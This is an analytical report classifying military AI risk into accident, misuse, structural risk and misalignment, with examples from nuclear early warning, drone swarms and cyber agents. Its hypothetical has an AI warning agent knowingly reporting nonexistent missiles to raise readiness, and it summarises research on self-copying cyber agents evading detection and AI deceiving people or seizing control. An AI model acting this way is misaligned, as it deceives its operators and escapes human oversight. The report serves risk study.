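# Accident, Misuse, Structural Risk and Misalignment as Pathways to Military AI Catastrophe

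## The four pathways and how to tell them apart

Military artificial intelligence is software that does jobs for armed forces that used to need human perception or judgement, such as finding a ship in a satellite image, ranking targets, steering a drone or drafting an intelligence report. Most faults in this software will do about as much harm as faults in other military equipment. Catastrophe is a concern because some of these armed forces hold nuclear weapons and may have only minutes to decide whether to use them. Military AI could contribute to a catastrophe through four broad pathways: it could fail (accident), someone could use it to do harm (misuse), it could change what rival states have reason to do (structural risk), or it could pursue a goal its operators did not intend (misalignment). People disagree about which pathway is the most dangerous, partly because they define these terms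 differently.

Catastrophes also need to be defined by size. A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills at least one million people across several regions over a period of minutes to several years. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A nuclear war could kill many millions of people without being an existential catastrophe, so a pathway can carry a large risk of global catastrophe but a small risk of existential catastrophe.

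Many of the scenarios involve *nuclear command and control*, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or prevents nuclear use. (American documents list communications separately and call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications.) A state has a *second-strike capability* if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Launch on warning* means launching nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. A government that doubts its second-strike capability has a reason to adopt launch on warning, which leaves it very little time to discover that an alarm is false.

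In 2026 armed forces use AI mostly outside nuclear systems, at least in the United States, where the public evidence is best. Scharre and Depp (2026), two defence analysts revisiting their 2024 article, report that the US Department of Defense is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. They write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat", though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. US forces used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Ordinary staff use it too. By the department's own count, reported in TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its generative AI service, within five months. Within nuclear command, the most concrete plans are for early warning. According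 to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, existing American systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and rely on human operators to interpret the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes AI as already being integrated without the safety frameworks to manage it. That is compatible with Scharre and Depp's account, since a low priority can also mean little attention to safeguards. In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of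 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The last step and the steep slope

By 2019, people who wrote about harm from AI mostly sorted it into two categories, misuse and accident. Misuse covered people using AI unethically, for instance to make a political deepfake. Accident covered AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and the standard example was a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories tend to capture only the last step in a chain of causes. Asking who misused the technology or which system misbehaved leads people to think of guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culprits. The chain often starts much earlier, and there may be better points at which to intervene.

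Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the outbreak of the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking schedules, so a government that mobilised its army had to do it quickly and all at once. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions, taken under uncertainty, into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but they could still have made a catastrophe more likely. The categories of accident and misuse leave out this possibility, so the example is useful even if the railways turn out to have mattered little.

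The article also supplies a test, which is to ask whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have greatly lowered the risk of a given harm. For example, a malicious person might have lacked the motive or the access, or an engineer might have been more careful. If the answer is yes, "misuse" or "accident" describes the case reasonably well. If the risk would have stayed about the same, because the next person in that position would have felt the same pressure, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

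AI and structure influence each other. AI can change the situation in which governments act. If better data processing let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The fighting that followed might not involve AI. Similarly, many analysts expect AI to help cyber attackers more than defenders, which could give states a reason to break into each other's networks early.

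The situation in turn affects how people build and run AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed brittle vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A domestic regulator can change incentives like these, but rival armed forces have no regulator above them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, thought his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". An accident with a weapon fielded for that reason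 would have a structural cause.

### Where misalignment belongs

The 2019 scheme has no separate category for misalignment. Its accident category, AI "behaving in unintended ways", covers both a car that misreads the road and one that reads the road correctly but drives somewhere its owners never wanted to go. Grouping these together is harmless for many purposes, but it causes trouble when someone proposes to keep military AI narrow. A *narrow system* is an AI for one bounded task, such as tracking submarines or classifying radar returns, however well it does that task. Narrowness plausibly leaves a system little room to pursue unintended goals, but it does nothing to stop the system from misreading a radar return. Analysts who call both failures accidents can't distinguish the risk the proposal might reduce from the one it would leave in place.

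*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks according to what a defender has to do. It concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, causing a blackout. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. This last condition is very close to the 2019 test,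 which is unsurprising because Dafoe is an author of both works.

Under this scheme, harm that the developer did not intend is misalignment if the system causes it *knowingly* and a mistake otherwise. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. Harm counts as misalignment if it has an *intrinsic* reason, one that the system could in principle predict because it lies in the system or its training. It is enough that researchers could read the reason off the model's internal activations, even if the system could not put it into words. Harm with an *extrinsic* reason, one that lies in the outside world, is a mistake. In their example, an AI jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral.

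Such a broad sense of "knowing" would make some ordinary errors in military systems count as misalignment. Shah and colleagues count a loan-scoring program with a bias against minority applicants as misaligned, because the bias is inside the program. By the same reasoning, a radar classifier that labels too many objects as missiles because its training data contained too many missiles would be misaligned, though most people would call it a bad classifier. Under this definition, keeping military AI narrow would remove much less misalignment than its advocates suppose, but only because the word would cover more cases. It therefore makes sense to reserve "misalignment" for systems that competently pursue a goal, and to count the bad classifier's errors as accidents.

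DeepMind's definition of misuse fits armed forces poorly too. It requires that a user cause harm against the developer's intent, which suits a company worried about hackers among its customers. But a government that orders a targeting system and then uses it to terrorise a neighbour may be doing what the developer intended, in which case the definition would not cover it.

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they think testing and other normal safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should do the same for AI. One precaution they list is to avoid deploying AI where the stakes are extreme. This is sensible, but the stakes in nuclear warning are inherently extreme, so their confidence about mistakes may not apply there. They also leave structural risks out of scope, because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions,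 which an AI developer cannot supply.

The most official classification is in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable output and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Accident and misalignment are therefore in one category again, although under separate headings. Systemic risks, which differ from structural risks, come from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The report discusses two, effects on jobs and effects on human autonomy. A nuclear power's fear for its submarines does not obviously fit this category,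 and a narrow military classifier is outside the report's scope because the report covers only general-purpose AI.

From here on, an *accident* is harm from a system that fails or makes a mistake without pursuing any aim against its operators' intent. *Misuse* is harm that a person or government deliberately causes with a system that works as designed. *Structural risk* is harm that arises because AI changes incentives among several actors, or because those incentives shape AI, so that correcting one actor or system would not prevent it. *Misalignment* means that a system competently pursues a goal that its developers and operators did not intend. A *pathway* is any of these four kinds of cause.

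### One false alarm, four causes

A hypothetical crisis makes the definitions easier to apply. Country A and Country B both have nuclear weapons and are in a dispute over a strait. A keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning. A's warning centre reports a dozen missiles on their way from B, and A's president has about ten minutes to decide what to do. In every version of the example, there are no missiles, but the reason for the false report is different.

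Suppose first that A's software sorts heat signatures from satellites and mistakes sunlight on high cloud for rocket exhaust, because its engineers never tested it with the sun at that angle. This is an accident, since the software has no aim and has simply made an error. More testing would have prevented it. A sceptical duty officer might have too, but the officer has seen the software get it right for years and passes the report upwards without checking it. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it is part of the accident.

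Misuse could start a war between A and B even if A's software were excellent. Hackers working for a third government that wants A and B to ruin each other could use an AI tool to break into A's satellite ground station and insert a recording of a real launch. The tool would do what the hackers asked, and A's software would correctly recognise a launch in the data it received. If A fired, the result would be a *catalytic war*, a war between two states that a third party provokes. Keeping the hackers out would prevent this, but testing the software under more kinds of sunlight would not.

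In the structural version, B has acquired AI that is good at finding submarines, so A can no longer count on its own submarines surviving a first strike. A's generals have told their contractor to make the warning software more sensitive. They know this will cause more false alarms, but they think a missed attack would be worse, and given what they know they may be right. This morning's alarm is one of the false ones they expected, with no hacker or fault involved. The single-agent test is about the level of risk over time, and one morning's alarm is only a sample of that risk. A less sensitive setting would have prevented this alarm, but new generals facing the same submarine-hunting AI would choose the same setting, so the risk would remain. Meanwhile, B sees A's missiles on a hair trigger and makes its own software more sensitive.

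The misalignment version requires that A has handed the whole warning picture to a much more general AI agent. A trained the agent on exercises that rewarded bringing forces to readiness quickly, so the agent learned to pursue readiness. The agent has satellite data showing an empty sky, but it reports a dozen missiles because nothing raises readiness faster. Better sensors would not stop this false alarm. Greater competence would fix the software that mistook sunlight for missiles, but here it would, if anything, make the false alarm more convincing.

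Real cases are messier. On 18 September 2026 CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring on intelligence that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to Hindustan Times' retelling, *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other. Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the boarding after examining the report more closely.

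Judged by its last step, this was an accident, with automation bias among the people who read the report. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone wanted a clash or that the chatbot was pursuing a goal. But there was also some structural risk. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to speed up the use of AI throughout the department, and officials said there was no single standard for checking what AI produces. News reports also disagree about who or what made the error. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which draws on the same CNN story, attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Hindustan Times attributes it to the chatbot. The remedy would be training analysts on the first account and fixing software on the second. CNN could not determine what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used,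 so the public record does not show which account is right.

### Is "accident or misuse" a false choice?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) thinks that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. He expects reckless deployment by people who ignore the costs to everyone else, as he would by default for any technology with large side effects and no regulation. He argues that calling the outcome an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. People will accept some risk to the world in return for a large personal benefit, and neither word describes that. Krueger later added that he objects mainly to pairing the words, which invites people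 to think that they cover every case.

Rohin Shah, who became lead author of the DeepMind paper two years later, replied that "structural", not "accident", suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still thought "structural" was often the better description. He worried that without it people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

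Much of this disagreement is about the word "accident". The definitions above avoid it by leaving blame out, so an accident can result from gross negligence. Krueger's exchange with another commenter, Steven Byrnes, raised a more substantive issue. Byrnes wanted to distinguish firmly between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does what they never wanted, and to call every bad outcome of the second kind an "accident", however reckless the designers had been. On that usage, most accidents in the existential-risk debate are cases of misalignment, which is another reason to separate the terms. But Byrnes agreed that accident versus misuse is a poor dichotomy, and gave the example of two countries at war that each tell a powerful AI to win. Both AIs do as they are told, and humanity dies in the crossfire, though neither country need have been a "bad actor". Krueger answered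 that even here it would be odd to say the designers intended the result, because intentions are always incomplete specifications. That seems right, and it means that some cases will be on the border of misalignment under any definition. In either case, the pressure on both countries to hand the war to an AI is structural.

Structural risk may not be a separate category, though, so adding a third or fourth category does not quite solve Krueger's problem. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Whittlestone and a colleague that Krueger recommends as a primer, treats structure primarily as a perspective. One can ask what incentives made any risk more likely, even one that is plainly an accident or misuse. The Uber crash, for example, involved bad incentives as well as some incompetence. The post does allow two looser groupings, both of which can include accidents and misuse.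 They match the two directions described in 2019: AI risks with structural causes, and risks such as nuclear war that AI makes more likely without being the immediate cause of harm.

A comment under the same post fills the gap between the two older categories with a scale from law. The scale runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of a side effect) and negligence (a risk the person should have known about) to accident in the strict sense, which nobody could have been expected to foresee. Country A's generals, who made their warning software more sensitive and knew what would follow, belong somewhere around recklessness. The scale grades only what people knew, so it can complement but not replace the structural question of why they went ahead.

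Whittlestone points out that if structure is a perspective, every risk can be examined structurally, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. One can still ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed. The same approach works for all four pathways. A pathway's *attributable share* is the fraction of total risk that would disappear if that pathway were removed. These shares can add up to more than 100%, because a war that needs both a faulty classifier and a hair-trigger posture would be prevented by removing either one, and so counts toward both shares.

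## What gives a military AI failure catastrophic scale

In the example of Country A and Country B, the false alarm had a different cause each time, but the weapon was always A's nuclear missiles. Cause and weapon need separate treatment because a pathway explains why something went wrong, while the number of deaths depends mostly on which weapon is used. A chatbot's mistake about a cargo ship might lead to a gunfight at sea, while a similar mistake about a missile launch, made by software that is no worse, could kill millions of people.

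*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) sets the threshold at one million deaths, which falls between the 10,000 that an older definition treated as probably too few and the 10 million it treated as clearly enough. The deaths must also fall across several regions, so a massacre of a million people in one city would not qualify. A long conventional war between great powers could qualify, and AI might have helped to start or prolong it.

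Maas and colleagues examine two ways in which military AI might cause a catastrophe of this scale. Autonomous weapons could kill people directly, or AI could make nuclear war more likely. They conclude that autonomous weapons cannot currently cause harm on this scale and that AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war has much higher potential to do so.

### Drone swarms

Lethal autonomous weapons engage targets without a human operator. A 2017 survey found 49 deployed weapon systems with targeting good enough to do this. Lawyers and diplomats have mostly argued about whether such weapons can comply with the laws of war and whether killing by machine offends human dignity. They have paid less attention to how many people the weapons could kill, though some campaigners now describe swarms of small armed drones as weapons of mass destruction.

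The physicist Anthony Aguirre has put numbers on this idea, which Maas and colleagues take up. Suppose that a small anti-personnel drone costs $100 and that half of all drones hit someone. An attack that causes 100,000 casualties then needs 200,000 drones, which cost $20 million. Doubling this to pay for delivery gives $40 million, or $400 per casualty. If everything scales in proportion, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, which many governments could afford. (Casualties can include the wounded, so a million deaths would cost more.)

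Scaling in proportion overstates what an attacker could achieve. The first drones would find people in the street, but later ones would find them indoors, and other cities would have had warning. The estimate also allows only $100 per drone for delivery, which has to cover carrying a short-range machine to a city that may be on another continent and releasing it along with hundreds of thousands of others.

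Maas and colleagues also doubt that swarms are good value for a state that wants to kill on this scale. A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, not much more than Aguirre's smaller attack, and could kill far more people. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million. If it killed 140,000 people, a low estimate for the Hiroshima bomb, that would be $35 per death, excluding the cost of the aircraft. These comparisons are rough. A 1969 United Nations study put the cost of a civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological weapons. Taken at face value, those figures would make a $400 drone casualty cheaper than a nuclear one. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look somewhat less cost-effective than most weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically,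 and that they need no fissile material or toxins.

A shortage of drones, the chapter's other main objection, is no longer a good reason to dismiss the scenario. In 2019 the defence information company Janes expected the world's armed forces to buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The scenario's two million drones would be a thousand times the second figure. Yet consumers bought around five million drones in 2020 alone, so the factories already existed, and Maas and colleagues accept that commercial supply chains might make an attack on this scale possible. Ukrainian officials have since put their country's own wartime drone output in the millions a year from 2024 onward. Most of these drones have human pilots, however, and the production totals do not show that anyone could release two million autonomous drones at once.

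The doubts that swarms could cause a catastrophe therefore rest mainly on the difficulty of delivering them, the defences against them and the other weapons an attacker could use. Fitting each drone with a bigger weapon would not help much, because those weapons would then be scarce. Terrorists would struggle to prepare such a large attack unnoticed, and a state with the industry to mount one might well have nuclear weapons already. Zak Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, thinks that swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima or Nagasaki but not that of most larger nuclear weapons. Opinions differ widely on when swarms might become a global danger. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risk, suggests that a drone would have to cost less than $1, a hundredth of Aguirre's price. Maas and colleagues allow for exceptions, notably drones that deliver other weapons of mass destruction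 and the use of drones for genocide.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons can kill on a catastrophic scale even if they can't be produced cheaply. The bombs of 1945 killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki, and some later weapons were thousands of times more powerful. Eight explosions as deadly as Hiroshima's would kill more than a million people.

According to historical estimates collected by Maas and colleagues, American nuclear war plans from 1955 would have killed about 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The 1962 plan, which used the whole US arsenal, would have killed about 285 million in the Soviet and Chinese bloc. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide once fallout on neutral and allied countries was included. Arsenals have shrunk since then, so these figures are not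 forecasts, but they show that blast, fire and fallout could exceed the threshold for catastrophe hundreds of times over.

None of those plans allowed for *nuclear winter*. The theory, which the astronomer Carl Sagan and colleagues publicised in 1983, is that burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. The Reagan administration said publicly that it had very little confidence that anyone could predict the effect. Internally, a Defense Department employee wrote that the government and scientists should be "a bit chagrined" at having overlooked the smoke.

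Recent estimates of famine deaths exceed any of the war plans' totals. Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict* describes a 2022 study in *Nature Food* that modelled a war between the United States, Russia and their allies. In the model, fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, world calorie production fell by as much as 90%, and more than five billion people, about 63% of humanity, starved. The study also estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan. Its smaller scenarios are still severe, including one cited in CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* in which the two countries fight for a week with about 100 weapons.

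These numbers depend on a long chain of assumptions. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, follows the chain from the choice of targets to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and finds that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The uncertainty is especially large for the fires and for human behaviour. Nobody knows how well a modern city would burn after blast had reduced much of it to rubble, or how much of the smoke would be black soot. The effect on climate also depends on how high the smoke rises, because rain and other processes clear it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay in the stratosphere for years. The death toll would depend too on whether governments share food, hoard it or stop trading.

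Some of the review's points suggest that the older estimates were too high. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half would be more likely. The National Academies propose more realistic cases of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, plus a single detonation. They ran no models and did not estimate deaths for these cases, so the review is an argument for better research and does not refute nuclear winter.

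A war between Russia and the United States would count as a global catastrophe however the dispute is resolved, since the explosions alone would be enough. The dispute matters more for a regional war. An exchange between India and Pakistan could kill many millions of people in South Asia, but under the several-regions condition it would be a global catastrophe only if the smoke, or the collapse of trade, killed people elsewhere. Whether an AI failure that set off such a war would count as a global catastrophe may therefore depend on how cities burn.

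### Cyber agents and pathogens

Attacks on infrastructure are a third possible means of mass harm. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe autonomous AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. They argue that armed forces would probably use these agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because the threat of civilian suffering helps coerce an enemy. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the country's leadership. Such incentives could lead governments to field the agents before testing them properly.

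Dubber and Lazar argue that runaway software could do more damage than a runaway drone because it can copy itself, while a drone is limited by its need for fuel, ammunition and maintenance. An agent that had spread parts of itself across many networks could lose some of its hosts and rebuild elsewhere, and defenders could never be sure that they had found every piece. Dubber and Lazar think such an agent would be hard to build, but much easier than a superintelligence. When they wrote, they considered reliable autonomous decision-making in the final stage of an attack the weakest of the capabilities it would need.

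Dubber and Lazar reject the objection that autonomous agents would be too fragile, arguing that software can read networks unusually easily because traffic follows published protocols. WannaCry and NotPetya, two much simpler malicious programs, spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage. Another objection is that large AI models would be detected as they moved between machines. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced companies without timely detection, and that an agent could install its full model on only a few machines.

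This is a reasonable case that such an agent could spread and persist, but a much weaker one that it would kill a million people. Dubber and Lazar give no death estimate. They define catastrophe as "enormous losses" from an event of low or unknown probability, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, is at the lower end of their definition. The damage in their best precedent was mainly financial. To kill a million people, an attack would probably have to cut off power or water in several regions for a long time, with repair crews unable to restore them by hand. That could happen, especially during a war, but the remedies the paper proposes (separate networks, manual controls and paper records) might prevent it. Cyber agents may be more dangerous for what they could do to nuclear command.

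Pathogens differ from all of these weapons because an infection can multiply after its release, so the number of weapons an attacker can build does not firmly limit the number of deaths. Natural pandemics have killed many millions. Biological weapons could clearly pass the threshold, but military AI seems a less direct route to them than to nuclear war. Governments already use AI to interpret intelligence and are considering it for missile warning, whereas a biological catastrophe would also require somebody to make and release a pathogen. Maas and colleagues mention drones as a possible means of delivery, but they think the scale would depend on the agent the drones carried, and they call the research very preliminary.

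### Extinction is a different threshold

Something that could kill a million people, or even a billion, may be unable to kill everyone. A small team at RAND, an American research organisation, investigated this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

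RAND's team thinks that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world. Humans are too numerous and too widely scattered to target directly, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* uses the same comparison with the dinosaurs to reach a much darker conclusion, that most humans would die in a similar mass extinction. The two views are compatible, because some people could survive even if most died. If 63% of humanity starved, about three billion people would remain, and even a disease that killed 99.99% would leave more than 800,000.

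The RAND team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although someone or something would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberate production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases was another plausible threat, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

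RAND found that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. If that is right, a faulty warning system or an arms race could lead to a war that kills billions, but killing the survivors would require deliberate action by a person or an AI. Misuse and misalignment would then account for a larger share of the risk of extinction than of the risk of global catastrophe.

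However, The Sociable also quotes the RAND report's warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so a nuclear war might lead to extinction slowly and without anyone intending it. An existential catastrophe also need not kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objects that an AI could take control after killing comparatively few people and then do what it liked with the rest. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led to the country's surrender. The analogy is loose, since a German army was already in the Netherlands. But the general point is sound, because RAND measured how hard it is to kill everyone, and taking permanent control may be easier.

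### Six routes from AI to nuclear war

Nuclear war is thus the means with the best-supported death toll and the clearest connection to military AI. Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make it more likely, and only the first involves handing nuclear decisions to a machine. Few states seem interested in doing that, though the Soviet Union came fairly close with Perimeter, a system that could launch the Soviet nuclear arsenal semi-automatically if sensors detected an attack and contact with the Kremlin failed. The public agreement between China and the United States to keep humans in control of nuclear use addresses this first route but does little about the other five.

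The chapter also distinguishes four kinds of escalation. Escalation is *intentional* when a state sees an advantage in it, *inadvertent* when a state acts on wrong information, *catalytic* when a third party provokes it, and *accidental* when human and machine failures combine to cause nuclear use without a properly informed decision. These terms describe how the war begins and do not correspond neatly to the four pathways. For example, a president who launches an attack because of a false report escalates inadvertently, whether the report came from a faulty classifier (an accident) or a sabotaged one (misuse).

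The routes to catastrophic scale also vary by country. An attacker who breaks into a network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces may be targeting only the conventional forces, but the defender could mistake this for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. This mistake is less likely in Britain, where nuclear command systems do not support conventional operations.

The table assigns each route to pathways using the definitions given earlier. These assignments are this report's, not the chapter's. Misalignment appears only in routes where a state gives a fairly general system freedom to pursue a goal. The routes are not equally probable, so the number of rows that list a pathway does not measure its share of the risk.

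| Route described by Maas and colleagues | How it could lead to nuclear use | Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear decisions | A system authorises a launch, or chooses targets after a launch order, without human supervision | Accident if it errs; misalignment if it pursues an unintended goal |
| Humans decide under more pressure | AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders merely believe that a rival's AI can do so, and they act on poor information | Structural risk |
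| AI runs systems around nuclear command | A failure in a power grid, an intelligence network or a platform that carries warheads spreads to nuclear forces | Accident; misalignment if a general agent runs the system |
| AI distorts information | Disinformation misleads decision-makers, possibly on behalf of a third party that wants a war | Misuse |
| AI helps attackers break into nuclear command | An intrusion disrupts warning or communications, or fear of one prompts a state to attack first | Misuse; structural risk |
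| AI weakens strategic stability more broadly | Drones track missile submarines or loiter near nuclear forces, and rival states rush unsafe systems into service | Structural risk; accident if a rushed system fails |

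## Accident: false warnings of attack and the people who check them

A narrow AI system with no authority to launch weapons could still help start a nuclear war by mistake. It would only have to report missiles that do not exist when the people who check its reports are inclined to believe them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise argues that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through miscalculation.

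### From the sensor to the president

The American warning system uses satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust and radars that track objects in flight. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, reconstruct what happens to its signals, mainly from unclassified accounts of the 1980s and 1990s. When one type of sensor indicates an attack, operators at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that runs the system) hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. Nearly all alarms end at this stage. If a different type of sensor confirms the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence that the threat is real, it calls a Missile Attack Conference and briefs the president and the defense secretary, who must decide whether to launch before incoming warheads could disrupt a coordinated reply. They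 would have at most about half an hour if the missiles came from another continent, and effectively no time if they came from a submarine close to the coast.

Requiring two types of sensor keeps most mistakes from reaching the president, but the rule is looser in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. In a very tense week, the intelligence already suggests an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD also worried about saboteurs, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

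AI could be used early in this chain, to decide which heat signatures and radar tracks deserve attention, or later, to merge the sensors' data into one assessment. In either role, it could pass all its tests and still fail in use. No country has fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers must train a classifier on test flights, space launches and simulations. They can measure how well it recognises those, but nobody knows how well it would recognise a real attack, with decoys, jamming and hundreds of launches at once. Harmless events are also hard to classify because they vary so much. A new commercial rocket or an odd reflection may resemble nothing in the training data, and many classifiers will still assign it to one of their existing categories, sometimes with a high confidence score.

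Two sensors protect against error only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. But if one in ten of the satellite's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the radar, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often. AI could create a new shared cause of error if the same software interprets both feeds. A single flaw in that software can produce two false alarms that look like independent confirmations, and a hacker who found the flaw could trigger it on purpose.

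### Why most alarms are false

An example shows how far a good warning system can mislead people. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99.9% of attacks, and on 1 day in 1,000 it reports an attack that is not happening. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there will be roughly one real attack and 100 false alarms. An alarm is therefore real about 1% of the time:

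P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.999) / (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0099

Now suppose that AI cuts false alarms tenfold and still detects 99.9% of attacks. There would then be ten false alarms for each real attack, so an alarm would be real about 9% of the time. This is a large improvement, but any given alarm would still probably be false.

Whether a better warning system makes a mistaken response less likely depends on the operators. Suppose it cuts false alarms from 100 to 10 per 100,000 days. If operators fail to catch 1% of false alarms under the old system, they will make one mistaken response in that time (100 × 1%). If the better system leads them to relax and they fail to catch 20%, they will make two (10 × 20%). The break-even point is a 10% failure rate under the new system. In general, the new system is safer only if false alarms fall by a larger factor than the operators'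 failure rate rises.

The jump from 1% to 20% is an assumption, but there are reasons people might get worse at checking. They would trust alarms more, and some of that extra trust would be justified, since each alarm is about nine times as likely to be real. They would also get less practice, because the new system gives a false alarm about every 27 years instead of every three, so an officer could spend a whole career in the warning centre without seeing one.

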